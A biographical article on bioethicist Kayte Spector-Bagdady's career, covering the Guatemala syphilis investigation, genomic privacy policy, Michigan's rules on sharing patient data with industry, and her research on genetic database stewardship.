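# Kayte Spector-Bagdady: career and work in health law, research ethics and medical AI

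## Law, bioethics and the Presidential Commission, to 2015

Kayte Spector-Bagdady is an American lawyer and bioethicist who studies how researchers and companies use people's health data and biospecimens, such as blood or tissue samples. She is the George E. Wantz Research Professor of Bioethics and a tenured associate professor at the University of Michigan Medical School, where she directs the ethics program, Michigan Bioethics.

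Spector-Bagdady finished a BA at Middlebury College in 2004, and a law degree and a master's in bioethics at the University of Pennsylvania in 2009, according to the University of Michigan's *Kayte Spector-Bagdady, JD, MBE*. She said in Michigan Medicine's podcast interview *The Bioethics of Data and A.I. in Healthcare* (2026) that she had not gone to Penn for the bioethics degree, but that the university happened to offer the two together and she took the chance.

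She then practiced law for a year as counsel to drug and medical device companies. In the University of Michigan's *Kayte Spector-Bagdady*, she describes her job as designing advertising aimed directly at consumers and training sales representatives to stay within the law. One of her examples is an advertisement for a genetic test that promises customers they will be able to "do things a little differently" for their health. That might be a harmless remark about lifestyle, or it might imply that the test diagnoses something. Under US law, a product counts as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing disease, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and devices, can infer that intent from the maker's advertising. If the advertisement does imply a diagnosis, the company could be selling a diagnostic device in violation of FDA law.

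The statute does not specify where that line falls, so she and her colleagues often relied on "best practice" recommendations that the industry had written for itself. This is what she calls the "gap" between a vague health law and the way a fast-moving market interprets and applies it. She also began to wonder how the industry's answers affected patients. The same advertisement could teach people about their options or persuade them that they did not need to see a doctor.

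### The Presidential Commission

In November 2009 President Barack Obama created the Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues, a panel of at most 13 experts, to advise him on ethical questions arising from medicine and technology. Under the White House's *Executive Order 13521* (2009), the panel could hold hearings, commission studies and do its own research, and federal departments had to help when its chair asked for information. It could recommend laws and policies but not make them, and it had no role in approving individual research projects. Amy Gutmann, then president of the University of Pennsylvania, chaired the commission. Its members served without pay, supported by a separate staff under an executive director.

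Spector-Bagdady joined the Commission's staff in 2010 and stayed until 2015. In her account for the University of Michigan, she was Associate Director for the whole period, but the Commission's 2011 staff list includes her among the researchers. By October 2012 she was one of two associate directors.

### The Guatemala investigation

Between 1946 and 1948, US Public Health Service doctors deliberately exposed people in Guatemala to syphilis, gonorrhea and chancroid, a bacterial infection that causes genital ulcers. John Cutler, who directed the work, gave his papers to the University of Pittsburgh in 1990. Susan Reverby, a professor at Wellesley College, found them there in 2003 and presented her findings in 2010. That October, Obama telephoned Guatemala's president to apologize. In November, he asked the Commission to investigate what had happened and to determine whether current rules adequately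 protect research participants. The commissioners left the second question for a later report.

The Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues spent nine months on the historical inquiry and published its findings in *Ethically Impossible* (2011). The acknowledgements name Brian Eiler, Eleanor Mayer and Spector-Bagdady as lead staff on the investigation. The Commission reviewed more than 125,000 pages of original records and over 550 published sources, and its staff searched nine archives. Several staff members traveled to Guatemala in May 2011 to meet the commission set up by the Guatemalan government. The Commission also asked that government for documents but received none. Most of the evidence therefore comes from Cutler, who wrote much of it years after the events, and the commissioners warned that some of his accounts contain inaccurate data.

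The researchers exposed 1,308 prisoners, soldiers and psychiatric patients to infection and documented some form of treatment for only 678 of them. They used sex workers, most of whom they had also infected, to transmit disease. To improve diagnostic tests, they drew blood, and in some cases spinal fluid, from 5,128 people from the same three groups, as well as children and leprosy patients. According to Yee's *Bioethics commission rules Guatemalan STD research unethical*, the Commission also found evidence of 83 deaths but could not determine how many were related to the experiments.

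The commissioners' best answer to the objection that it is unfair to judge doctors of the 1940s by today's standards came from Indiana. In 1943 and 1944, several of the same researchers had exposed inmates of the federal prison at Terre Haute to gonorrhea. The planners insisted on volunteers and drafted a form that explained the risks, partly in slang that prisoners would know. They ruled out psychiatric patients because such patients could not give voluntary consent. Joseph Moore, who chaired the planning committee, later chaired the panel that approved the Guatemala research. Psychiatric patients were among the main subjects of that research, and no record of consent exists for it.

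The report's title refers to another piece of evidence, an April 1947 article in which the science editor of *The New York Times* wrote that it would be "ethically impossible" to inject people with syphilis to test a preventive treatment. Cutler read the article, worried that it would draw criticism, and urged his superior to keep the Guatemala work more secret. The commissioners concluded that the researchers knew the relevant moral rules and broke them, and that they and the officials behind them were morally blameworthy. Spector-Bagdady helped assemble the record on which the commissioners based that verdict.

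The Commission made policy recommendations in its second report. The commissioners had asked federal departments for information on the studies they funded. According to The World (2013), the Pentagon took more than seven months to answer because it had no central database. The Commission could not tell how well researchers followed the rules on consent and review in every study. It recommended that the government set up a public website with information about human research.

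### The genetics report

Spector-Bagdady was Associate Director for the Commission's next large inquiry into research and privacy, which covered whole genome sequencing, the process of determining a person's complete DNA. In 2013 she presented the results at a Tufts University event, whose program is the Institute for Global Leadership's *A Response to The Report on Privacy and Progress* (2013). Researchers expected the price of sequencing to drop soon to $1,000, from an estimated $2.5 billion in 2000, according to The Regulatory Review's *Protecting Privacy in DNA Sequencing* (2012).

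The Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues held four public meetings, invited public comment and asked 18 federal agencies how they safeguarded genetic data for its report *Privacy and Progress in Whole Genome Sequencing* (2012). Six of the agencies sponsored genetic or genomic studies. The central difficulty is that most of the expected benefits of this research go to society, while the risks fall on the people who share their data and, to some extent, on their relatives, who have not consented. Protection also varied widely by state. Only about half the states had any protection against secret genetic testing, and in many states a stranger could legally pick up someone's discarded coffee cup and send the saliva to a sequencing company.

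The commissioners looked for a minimum of protection that would still leave room for research, and made 12 recommendations. They rejected a complete ban on sharing, which would solve the privacy problem, because it would override people who want to contribute their data and hold back medical advances that might benefit them. The most important recommendation was a consistent floor of privacy protection across the states, however someone obtained the data, with a ban on sequencing a person's genome without consent. The commissioners also recommended that database managers strip names and other traditional identifiers from the data whenever possible, and that consent forms explain how researchers might use the data later and how much control the person would keep. They said people should learn in advance that sequencing is likely to turn up "incidental findings", such as a risk of a disease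 that nobody was looking for, and whether anyone will tell them what was found.

Jeremy Gruber, president of the Council for Responsible Genetics, a campaigning organization, said in the Progress Educational Trust's *US bioethics panel urges privacy protection in new era of genome sequencing* that the recommended measures would be an improvement but did not go far enough. Philippidis, a journalist at *Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News*, had few objections to the recommendations but complained that they lacked a framework for carrying them out. That complaint is partly fair, because an advisory panel can say who should write the missing law even though it cannot write it, and only one of the 12 recommendations names a particular government office.

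### One blood sample under three sets of rules

The inquiry also surveyed a body of law that recurs in the rest of Spector-Bagdady's work. The United States has no general statute on genetic privacy. The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 stops health insurers and employers from discriminating based on genetic tests, but it does not keep the results private or apply to life or disability insurance. Most of the protection comes from two other sources.

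HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996, covers identifiable health information held by health care providers, insurers and the businesses that work for them. The Common Rule, a set of regulations, protects people who take part in federally funded research. It requires informed consent. An institutional review board (IRB), a committee that includes scientists, ethicists and community members, must also review a study before researchers can ask anyone to enroll.

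Neither HIPAA nor the Common Rule restricts research on data that have been de-identified by its standard. Under HIPAA, a hospital can remove 18 kinds of identifier, such as names, addresses, dates and medical record numbers, and may then use or disclose the rest without restriction. Under the Common Rule, work on existing data counts as research on human subjects only if the researcher knows, or can readily find out, whose data they are. De-identification matters most for secondary research, which uses data or specimens first collected for another purpose, such as medical care or an earlier study. According to *Exempting low-risk health and medical research from ethics reviews*, the 2018 revision of the Common Rule also exempts some secondary research on identifiable specimens, for instance where the identity of the subjects "cannot be readily ascertained".

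A woman gives a tube of blood at a university hospital because her doctor ordered a test. HIPAA protects the result, so the hospital needs her permission to publish it, though not to send it to her insurer for payment. If the hospital then removes her name and other identifiers from the leftover blood and gives it to a geneticist to sequence, HIPAA no longer applies. Neither does the Common Rule, because the geneticist cannot readily tell whose blood it is. As a result, no IRB has to review the project and nobody has to ask the woman.

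Suppose instead that a federally funded research team asks her for the same tube of blood. An IRB must first approve the study. She then gets a consent form describing the procedures, the risks, the confidentiality of her records and her right to withdraw. Even if she is in the same building, she has been told far more and can refuse.

Finally she sends a sample, more likely saliva than blood, to a consumer testing company. The company is ordinarily neither a health care provider under HIPAA nor a recipient of federal research money, so her main protection is the contract she accepted. According to the legal scholar Henry Greely, the law in effect treats consumer genetic testing as an ordinary consumer service, open to claims over false advertising, breach of contract or injury and to little else. In Health Data Management's *Presidential Commission Seeks More Protection for Genetic Data*,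 Gutmann said that people's most personal data are "treated differently depending on who took your sample".

De-identification is a doubtful safeguard. In January 2013, three months after the genetics report, Melissa Gymrek and colleagues showed that they could identify nearly fifty research participants from supposedly private data by inferring surnames from genealogy databases and searching the internet. *Found Your DNA on the Web* (Gutmann and Wagner, 2013) discussed the case soon afterward. Spector-Bagdady still thinks the legal line is badly drawn. She told Michigan Medicine that the laws protect people well against physical harm, but that for data they are too strict in some respects and too weak in others, since people care about what happens to their specimens even when no name is attached.

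### The governance gap

While still on the staff, she returned to the question from her year in practice, this time through consumer testing. She and her colleague Elizabeth Pike wrote an article, in their own names and not the Commission's, on when a genetic test is a medical device. *Consuming Genomics* (Spector-Bagdady and Pike, 2014) traces how slowly an answer came. In 2007, two companies began selling consumers an interpretation of 0.03% of their genome for $1,000. The FDA acted in earnest only in 2010, after one firm announced that it would sell tests in Walgreens drugstores. In 23 letters, the agency told companies that their tests were devices and needed its clearance or approval. Many firms then brought in a doctor to order the test, or collapsed. In November 2013, the FDA halted the health-related product of 23andMe, the best-known company still operating.

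By then companies had found a way around regulation. Some sold only the raw genetic data, and others sold only the interpretation. Raw data probably falls outside the definition of a device. Interpretation might fall within it, but any attempt to regulate what is arguably speech would face a First Amendment challenge. Spector-Bagdady and Pike proposed that the FDA treat an interpretation service as a bundle of small products and concentrate on the dangerous ones. The agency would focus on results such as breast cancer risk, where an error could lead a woman to have her breasts removed, rather than on harmless ones such as earwax type. This would save the agency a good deal of work, although someone would still have to sort the results by risk and keep doing so as the science changed.

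In her account for the University of Michigan, she concludes from these years that legislatures act too fast, because they must turn science into policy before a deadline, often without the time to absorb the research or the knowledge to understand it. She argues that agencies are too slow and end up applying outdated regulations to new technologies. Companies fill the gap with their own rules, and will tend to choose ones that sell the product.

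The history of consumer testing supports her point about agencies. Her complaint about legislatures is that lawmakers have little time to study a question once they take it up. This can be reconciled with the genetics report, even though Congress passed its law against genetic discrimination 18 years after the Human Genome Project began, because a late law can still be rushed. She wanted more flexible governance, based on evidence about how the market for genetic data works. That evidence required people who understood both genetics and empirical research methods, and in 2015 she left Washington for a postdoctoral fellowship at the University of Michigan.

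## Rules for sharing patient data with companies, 2015–2021

Spector-Bagdady spent 2015 to 2016 as a fellow at Michigan's Center for Bioethics and Social Sciences in Medicine (CBSSM), the program that later became Michigan Bioethics. Her subject was data governance, and she later told Michigan Medicine that interviewers at some other universities had said nobody could build a career on it because nobody would care about it. After the fellowship, she joined the medical school's faculty as an assistant professor of obstetrics and gynecology. By 2019 she was also chief of the center's research ethics service, which advises researchers who run into ethical problems in their studies.

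In *Best practices from the field*, a talk to the National Academy of Medicine, Spector-Bagdady (2020) argued that US law regulates health data and biospecimens according to how they were acquired, but the people they come from care about how they are used. This argument underlies most of this work.

### What patients object to

How much patients object depends on who gets the data. In a 2017 survey by Jagsi and colleagues, which she cited in the talk, 9% of cancer patients were uncomfortable with university researchers having access to their de-identified medical information, compared with 16% for drug companies and 48% for insurers. In her own 2018 survey, with De Vries and others, 67% of respondents thought it important to be notified of commercial use of specimens, and 77% were uncomfortable with a university hospital using specimens to generate income. The questions differ too much for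 a direct comparison, but the hospital's own profit seems to trouble people at least as much as a drug company's involvement.

A 2022 national survey compared attitudes toward commercial and university use. About 2,000 people watched a video about a fictitious patient and the rules on access to her data and samples, then rated how much they would want notice in eight scenarios (Clinical Research News, *Public More Protective Of Their Health Information Than Their Biospecimens*, 2022). *Consent Does Not Scale* (Spector-Bagdady, 2023) reported that most respondents called it "very true" that they wanted notice of commercial use of their specimens, even without identifiers, and that they were more likely to want notice of commercial than of university use. People who want notice would not necessarily refuse, and their survey answers may not match what they would do when given a real form.

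People can also agree to commercial use without understanding that they have. The consent form for one cancer-sequencing study stated that companies could profit from discoveries and that participants would not. When Spector-Bagdady and her colleagues interviewed people involved in the study, one patient did not remember the form, believed the university had promised to give nothing to outsiders, and talked about getting a lawyer. A clinician hoped "we aren't selling it to 23 and Me!" Federal rules deal mainly with what the form says, but in the 2020 talk she cited a review that found conversation was the only method that consistently improved participants' understanding.

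### The Michigan policy

Michigan's leaders had asked their patients and research participants for advice. According to the National Academy of Medicine's *Sharing Health Data* (2022), they trusted the university as a whole and supported broad data sharing within it, with or without explicit consent, but were uncomfortable with the university giving data to a company without express permission.

The law did not require that permission. In 2020, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues including Ray Hutchinson, Erin Kaleba and Sachin Kheterpal noted in *Sharing Health Data and Biospecimens with Industry*, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, that regulations at the time gave institutions "substantial discretion" over de-identified data and specimens. The University of Chicago, for example, shared five years of de-identified records on all its adult patients with Google for work on machine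 learning. Dinerstein sued, arguing among other things that the university had taken unlawful payment in the form of a perpetual license to the resulting models. A federal court dismissed the case in September 2020, according to the NIH Collaboratory's *Data Sharing and Privacy and Consent Implications for the Collaboratory* (2021).

Since 2018, University of Michigan research staff have offered participants a separate consent form for sharing outside the university, in addition to the form for the study itself. Staff must first discuss the form with each participant and assess whether the participant understands it. Anyone who signs permits the university to share their samples and information with researchers around the world, "including those working for companies". The form also states, "You will not have rights to these discoveries or any proceeds from them."

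If a particular company later wants someone's samples, the university tells that person about the company and the project, although the signature already covers every approved industry use. Participants can withdraw, which stops further sharing but does not recover what a company already holds. If people decline, the university marks their samples and health records as off limits to industry, but its own researchers may still use them with a broader consent and ethics board approval. According to Gavin in *As Hospitals Walk Tightrope of Patient Data Sharing*, more than half of the volunteers staff asked have agreed.

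Even with a signature, proposals also go to the Human Data and Biospecimen Release Committee, on which Spector-Bagdady is the ethicist. The committee reviews transfers of individual people's data or specimens to companies, foundations, medical specialty societies and other nongovernmental bodies, whether or not names are attached. Sharing with another university needs no review unless it involves a commercial platform, such as an industry-supported disease registry. Summaries that disclose nothing about individuals are exempt, as are data from company-sponsored clinical trials whose participants have already agreed to the sponsor receiving them.

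The committee can also make exceptions, mainly for rare diseases, where it may weigh the importance of a new treatment against each participant's right to decide about industry use. Staff may ask the original donors for new consent if they can still reach them.

Michigan's rules go further than the federal Common Rule, which since its 2018 revision has required researchers to disclose, where relevant, that they may use specimens for commercial profit and whether the participant will share in it. Michigan applies the same idea to data and to material collected before the revision. Most outright rejections involve older samples, because nobody told the donors that companies might receive them and the university often has no easy way to reach those donors.

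The committee meets every two weeks and takes on about three new proposals each time. Between 2019 and the National Academy of Medicine report, it reviewed more than 250 projects and rejected 15 (about 6%), either because the original consent did not disclose enough or because the company's terms were unacceptable. The low rate might mean that researchers learn to submit only proposals that will pass, or that the committee is lenient, but it is impossible to tell which from the count alone. Nearly all the projects were research partnerships rather than outright sales.

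The committee's members were university administrators and faculty. In 2022, including patients was still a goal. Kheterpal, who helped write the policy, also worked on research grants from Apple and Merck. Such grants are common in medical research, but they are a good reason to want outsiders on the committee.

### One proposal from start to finish

Suppose a kidney specialist at Michigan wants to send a drug company blood samples and de-identified records from 1,000 people who took part in her past research. The IRB, the sponsored research office, the data office or someone in her department notices that a company is involved and refers the proposal to the committee. She fills in a checklist covering her reasons, the data she wants to send and how identifiable they are, the consent she has, and who will receive the data. If she wanted to send only a table of averages, she could stop here.

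The committee then looks at what each participant agreed to. Suppose 600 people signed the company form and 150 declined it. The other 250 gave blood in 2014, under a form that did not mention companies. The 600 samples can go to the company. The 150 stay at Michigan, and so do the 250, even though federal law would let the hospital send them once staff removed the identifiers. If the disease were rare and the old samples hard to replace, the specialist could ask for an exception or try to contact the donors.

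The company must then agree by contract to use the data only for research and not to try to identify the people they came from, as Gymrek's team had done using genealogy databases in 2013. If the company refuses, the committee rejects the project. If a participant later withdraws, Michigan sends the company no more of that person's data.

The specialist has lost 400 of her 1,000 participants, and most of those 400 never said no.

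### Shadow health records

A company that gathers health data for itself needs no such committee. In a 2019 article in *Science*, Spector-Bagdady and three other legal scholars, Nicholson Price, Margot Kaminski and Timo Minssen, described what they called "shadow health records". Price and Spector-Bagdady explained the term to Crawford, in *A Shadow of Oneself*, as a collection of health-related data outside the health system that still gives detailed insight into a person's health. The data come from fitness trackers, health apps, internet searches, social media posts, store loyalty cards and consumer DNA tests. Some come from medical information that HIPAA no longer covers.

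Much of this data is not obviously about health. Spector-Bagdady told Michigan Medicine about "health proxy data", such as a drugstore purchase of insulin, which suggests diabetes. A phone's location can show that its owner goes to a bar every day after work or visited a reproductive health clinic. Some companies combine data from different places and sell the result, though people tend to assume that what they share in one place stays there.

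Researchers can use such records to study how genes, habits and surroundings interact in a disease like asthma. Insurers could use them to identify and avoid expensive patients. Spector-Bagdady told Gavin, in *Medical ‘Shadow Records’ and ‘Black Box’ Tools Need More Light*, that industry can help innovation, but that "relying on loopholes to collect personal health data without knowledge is predatory".

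By then the European Union required companies to have a legal basis, such as consent, for processing personal data and to collect no more than they needed. California let its residents ask businesses to delete their information and opt out of its sale. In an interview, Price and Spector-Bagdady said state laws were inadequate because data cross state lines so easily, and they wanted a comprehensive national law. But they also said that regulating shadow records would "unacceptably constrain innovation". These views are hard to reconcile unless the national law focused on transparency and accountability, which they also called for, and left most data collection alone.

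### Heavier rules for universities

In *Governing secondary research use of health data and specimens* (*Journal of Law and the Biosciences*, 2021), Spector-Bagdady argued that companies face lighter rules than federally funded researchers at academic medical centers, which gives companies an advantage in building the enormous datasets that the most promising research needs.

In her 2020 talk, Spector-Bagdady compared 23andMe with All of Us, a federal research program with a budget of $2.16 billion through 2026. All of Us had medical records from 112,000 participants, and 23andMe had genetic and health information on 10 million. But the company's participants were less diverse: about 80% were white and educated, while 80% of those in All of Us came from groups that medical research had underrepresented.

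University researchers increasingly went to companies for data. Spector-Bagdady found that publications using private genetic data rose from 4 in 2011 to 57 in 2017. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, had at least partly funded 45% of the publications. In 43%, a reader could not tell what kind of consent the people whose data was used had given. She worried that companies were becoming gatekeepers. A company can decide which studies go ahead, prevent others from checking the results, or raise its prices after a change of leadership.

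The NIH figure is also relevant to her argument that universities had bargaining power they were not using. Federal money passed through them, and companies wanted to work with their experts, so universities acting together could have demanded better terms than researchers negotiating one by one. In *The Genetic Data Market* (2025), Spector-Bagdady repeats the argument but concedes that universities now have less federal funding to offer.

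She did not expect the federal government to close the gap. In 2015, regulators proposed extending the Common Rule to all human biospecimens, identifiable or not. About 1,520 public comments discussed the idea, and roughly 1,480 of them opposed it. Her 2021 article therefore recommends that academic medical centers set their own standards for selling what they collect, for their researchers' use of company data, and for the consent they seek from patients.

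If universities already carry too much of the burden, a remedy like Michigan's policy adds to it, and competitors can still do only what the law requires. Spector-Bagdady answers that standards protect future access to data, because patients who feel deceived may stop contributing it. This prediction is plausible, but nothing in the committee's record so far tests it.

### Who joins the biobank

Michigan's own records revealed another drawback of asking permission. The Michigan Genomics Initiative is a biobank, a store of specimens linked to health records. In *Respecting Autonomy And Enabling Diversity*, Spector-Bagdady, Tang and colleagues (2021) compared everyone aged 18 or over who visited Michigan Medicine between April 2012 and December 2019 with the patients eligible for the biobank and those who joined it. Recruiters aimed to approach all adults having blood drawn before surgery,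 since such patients have time to talk and are already giving blood.

| | All adult patients | Eligible for the biobank | Joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,242,826 | 95,206 | 67,687 |
| Median age | 50.7 | 56.2 | 56.0 |
| White | 69.8% | 86.7% | 89.7% |
| Black | 7.3% | 7.0% | 5.1% |
| Asian | 4.7% | 2.1% | 1.5% |
| Hispanic (any race) | 2.3% | 2.2% | 1.9% |

The biobank enrolled 71.1% of eligible patients. Among white patients, 26.4% declined, compared with 47.6% of Black patients and 48.1% of Asian patients. If Black patients had agreed as often as white patients, the biobank would have included roughly 1,400 more of them.

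The choice of whom to ask mattered at least as much. Judging from the percentages in the table, about 9.5% of white patients were eligible, compared with about 7% of Black patients and 3.4% of Asian patients. More than 80,000 of the hospital's roughly 90,000 Black patients were never asked to consent. The white share jumped partly because the hospital recorded race far more completely for surgical patients than for others. But among patients recorded as white, Black or Asian, the Black share still fell from 8.9% to 7.3% at the eligibility stage and to 5.3% after consent.

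The study's main weakness is that the researchers did not know which patients recruiters had approached, so they treated every eligible patient as having been asked. If recruiters missed Black patients more often, some of the patients counted as declining were never asked. The researchers also could not find out why people refused. The recruitment materials were available only in English, which may partly explain the pattern.

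The biobank's consent is also separate from the company form, and the "more than half" figure for that form isn't broken down by race. Still, patients who sign the company form agree to more. If the same groups decline it at higher rates, the data Michigan can share with companies will be less representative than its biobank, and drugs or diagnostic tools developed from that data may work less well for the people left out. Spector-Bagdady and colleagues describe this as a tension between respect for persons, which requires giving people a choice, and justice, which requires that different communities benefit from research. Michigan's general clinical records are more diverse. Researchers can use them for low-risk studies without separate research consent, but those patients have received little more than a privacy notice.

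Spector-Bagdady told Michigan Medicine that it is fine for some groups to decline more often, and that the university should therefore be "asking more people" from those groups, "not fewer". An obvious first step is to recruit in places other than the surgical waiting area. At the 2021 rates, recruiters would have to approach Black patients about 1.4 times as often as white patients to enroll equal proportions of each. This is achievable and leaves everyone free to refuse, but it doesn't address people's reasons for refusing, and a group that is asked more often may reasonably wonder why.

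Michigan has moved partly in this direction. Michigan Medicine's *Michigan Genomics Initiative (MGI)* still describes recruiting adult surgical patients, but the University of Michigan's *Michigan Genomics Initiative* reports that the biobank's data now come from 15 studies and more than 89,000 people. A separate University of Michigan study, *Michigan and You*, aims to enroll people who reflect the country's diversity in race, geography and health.

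For patients who have not joined a study, Spector-Bagdady favored notice without an opt-out, which is weaker than the 2018 form. In *Consent Does Not Scale* she argued that asking every patient about every specimen is too expensive, can skew who is represented, and does not generally improve understanding. She concluded that the public interest in low-risk specimen research usually outweighs a patient's interest in consenting, but that hospitals can hardly justify failing to tell patients about commercial use. Researchers would probably lose few specimens under this approach, but a patient who objects after reading the notice can only go to another hospital. She acknowledged that nobody yet knew whether such notices would preserve patients' trust or drive some of them away from care.

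### Use beyond Michigan

The Michigan policy attracted attention elsewhere. Spector-Bagdady's University of Michigan profile states that the National Academy of Medicine published it as a "best practice" and that the World Health Organization described it in a report on the ethics of artificial intelligence for health. The first claim slightly overstates the Academy's support. The Academy included Michigan as one of 11 case studies, based on interviews with Spector-Bagdady, Kheterpal and a colleague, and expressly declined to endorse the contents. Its report is good evidence of how the policy works and of interest in it, but it is not an independent evaluation. Spector-Bagdady wrote in 2023 that most academic medical centers still preferred to follow the law and do no more.

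## Center leadership, grants and research on genetic databases, 2020–2026

While Spector-Bagdady worked on Michigan's sharing rules, she was also moving up at CBSSM, where she had been a fellow. She was its associate director when her biobank study appeared in 2021, according to the U-M Institute for Healthcare Policy and Innovation's *Study shows how bias can creep into medical databanks*. She later became interim co-director and still held that title in the summer of 2024. In 2022, the American Society for Bioethics and Humanities gave the center its Cornerstone Award, the society's highest honor for an institution.

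In January 2025, the medical school made CBSSM part of a larger center under Lisa Harris, a professor of obstetrics and gynecology. The U-M Institute for Healthcare Policy and Innovation (2025) described the new center as an expansion of the school's Center for the History of Medicine that links it with bioethics, medical arts and a program on health and spirituality. The school has since added "Ethics" to the name, which is now the Center for History, Humanities, Arts, Social Sciences and Ethics in Medicine.

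CBSSM's ethics work continues there as Michigan Bioethics. Spector-Bagdady directs it with Christian Vercler, a plastic surgeon, according to the University of Michigan's *CHHASSEM Areas*. The university's *Michigan Bioethics* lists two other leaders, the head and neck surgeon Andrew Shuman and Janice Firn, who teaches in the medical school's department of learning health sciences. The program's clinical ethics service advises staff across the hospital on difficult cases, and its research ethics service advises investigators from study design to the release of results. The program also teaches faculty, staff and trainees, and publishes its own research, such as Firn and two colleagues' review of ethics consultations for patients with eating disorders.

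Spector-Bagdady is the first holder of the Wantz professorship and chairs the medical school's Research Ethics Committee. According to her University of Michigan profile, she was the first person to earn tenure in the medical school with a law degree as her highest qualification. Biographies that call her an assistant professor or co-director of CBSSM are out of date.

### Grants and national service

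Her first large grant, K01HG010496, came from the National Human Genome Research Institute, part of NIH, and ran from May 2019 to February 2024. A K01 award supports a researcher's training as well as her project. The amount for fiscal year 2020 was $174,971, according to NIH's *Genetic data partnerships*. She proposed to find out why academics use private or public genetic data, develop a survey to measure those reasons, and identify gaps in the rules.

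A second NIH grant, from August 2022 to May 2026, funded her research on hospitals that share patient data with companies. It paid $466,507 in its first year, according to NIH's *Hospitals Sharing Patient Data and Biospecimens with Commercial Entities*. Her earlier research had found that Black and Hispanic people were more likely to say they were uncomfortable with such sharing. She therefore planned to study what hospitals do and then ask a diverse group of patients which practices they would accept. An older biography from the Milbank Memorial Fund, a health policy foundation, credits her with $3 million in NIH funding. If both grants paid the same amount every year as in the years given above, they would account for about $2.7 million of that.

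She is also a Faculty Scholar of the Greenwall Foundation, which funds work in bioethics. In 2019, she was a Health Law Scholar of the American Society of Law, Medicine & Ethics, according to the American Heart Association's *Kayte Spector-Bagdady, J.D., M.Be*.

In 2022, the Heart Association asked her to chair its committee on data privacy and security. By her account for the University of Michigan, she led the development of the association's new policy on collecting and using data, which covers a $462 million portfolio. She has since served on a National Academies committee, set up at the request of Congress, that examined how newborn screening systems work and how researchers use them. These systems test babies for serious diseases soon after birth.

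Spector-Bagdady publishes in general medical and science journals, including the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *JAMA*, *Science* and *Nature Medicine*, in the health policy journal *Health Affairs*, and in law and bioethics journals. She is an associate editor of the *American Journal of Bioethics*, which published her 2025 article "The Genetic Data Market".

### Why researchers use the data they use

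The K01 project began with her count of academic publications that used private genetic data. In 172 of them, researchers analyzed data that a company already held, and they sent in new samples in only 6. The count could not show why they had gone to a company or what they had agreed to in return. Spector-Bagdady (2020) wrote in a blog post that private databanks let academics do important work they could not do before. But NIH had tried hard to get the researchers it funds to share data, and nobody knew how universities' contracts with companies dealt with data sharing.

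Between March and July 2020, Spector-Bagdady and her colleagues interviewed 23 US academic geneticists for 30 to 60 minutes each. Eleven had recently published work using a private company's data, and the other 12 had used data held by a university, a government or a research consortium. *A Double-Edged Sword* (Spector-Bagdady, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) reported part of the results. Her co-authors included Kerry Ryan and Scott Roberts at Michigan and Amy McGuire, who directs the ethics center at Baylor College of Medicine.

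The interviewees cared most about easy access. Collecting genetic data is slow and expensive, and one of them called it "one of the most horrific experiences known to man". The size of the database was also important. A genome-wide association study looks for genetic variants linked to a disease by comparing thousands of people, and with too few people it finds nothing reliable. A junior researcher with a small grant cannot recruit thousands of volunteers before the university decides on her promotion, but she can apply to use a database that already has data from that many people. Once she knows the database and someone who works there, she tends to go back to it, and her students keep using it in their next jobs.

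The interviewees were much less keen to share their own data. Preparing a dataset for others takes technical skill and knowledge of the study, so senior researchers often give the job to postdoctoral fellows, who get little credit for it. Another team might also use the data to publish a discovery first. NIH lets researchers spend grant money on sharing, but that leaves less for the research, and the grant may end before most of the work is due. Interviewees complained that other researchers uploaded only a fraction of what a useful reanalysis would need. In a survey published in 2002, 80% of the geneticists who had withheld data cited the effort of sharing as a reason.

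The team then used the interviews to write an online survey, which ran from June to December 2022. *Genetic Researchers' Use of and Interest in Research With Diverse Ancestral Groups* (Jaffe, Greene and colleagues, 2024) reported the first results. Roberts, McGuire and Ryan were again among the co-authors, with Brian Zikmund-Fisher and Erica Marsh. The team emailed researchers who had recently published papers using human genetic databases, and 273 of them completed the survey. Another 21 respondents came through the American Society of Human Genetics, for a total of 294.

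The reported response rate of 20.4% is based only on people who opened the email. About 14% of the 1,911 people who received the email completed the survey. People with strong opinions about databases may have been more likely to answer, though the invitation did not mention diversity.

### What each data steward allows

A data steward is the government body, consortium or company that holds a database and decides who may use it. In the survey, 84% of researchers had worked with government stewards and 21% with private ones.

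*Differences Between Government, Consortium, and Private Database Stewards* (Greene, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) reports that private stewards generally imposed the most restrictions and were the least likely to let researchers release the full dataset at the end of a study. One interviewee had submitted a paper to a journal that asked for a revision and required the data to be available. The company holding the data refused to allow this, and the journal rejected the paper. The researcher felt that the company had not been candid about this restriction beforehand. Another interviewee said the same company let outside researchers publish results for at most 10,000 genetic variants per paper, citing its customers' privacy. The interviewee did not accept this reason, because researchers can round the published figures and replace the real frequencies of variants with public ones.

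Government stewards were the least likely to insist on approving a paper before submission or on being named as co-authors. Co-authorship gives whoever supplied the data a say in which results appear and how the paper interprets them. Access to government data is often free, but researchers may need their own storage, software and technical staff. A user of UK Biobank, a large British database, said that without such support "the answers turned out rubbish". A free database can therefore cost more than one that charges for access and helps with the analysis.

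When choosing a database, researchers gave more weight to access and features such as size than to later limits on publishing or sharing. This is understandable, since a researcher needs data now and may not run into the publication rules for two years. But much of the harm falls on other people, who cannot check the results or build on them. More than half of the respondents had used federal funds for such research, so the public sometimes pays for studies whose data it cannot see. One interviewee pointed out that the same happens in ordinary care, when a federal insurance program pays for a patient's genetic test and the testing company keeps the data.

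It is less clear whether academics are using private databases more. In her 2025 article, Spector-Bagdady writes that they are, citing her earlier count of publications, which ended in 2017. Greene and colleagues, including Spector-Bagdady, describe a recent trend away from private databases and toward government and consortium ones. They suggest that researchers who have a choice can put data quality first. Both descriptions could be true of the periods they cover. Greene and colleagues' description is the better guide to the present because it covers the later period, though it is based on researchers' self-reports, not a new count of papers.

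### The disagreement over diverse data

About 78% of the participants in a major catalog of genome-wide studies are of European ancestry, and 2.4% are of African ancestry. Participants of African ancestry contributed 7% of the catalog's links between genes and traits, because African populations are genetically very diverse. Leaving them out makes the science less useful to people of African descent and worse for everyone.

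In the interviews, none of the 23 researchers mentioned diversity when asked how they had chosen a database. In the survey, most respondents said they wanted to work with data from groups they had not yet studied. Spector-Bagdady attributes the difference to the questions, since the interviewers asked what researchers looked for and the survey asked whether they would be interested in such data.

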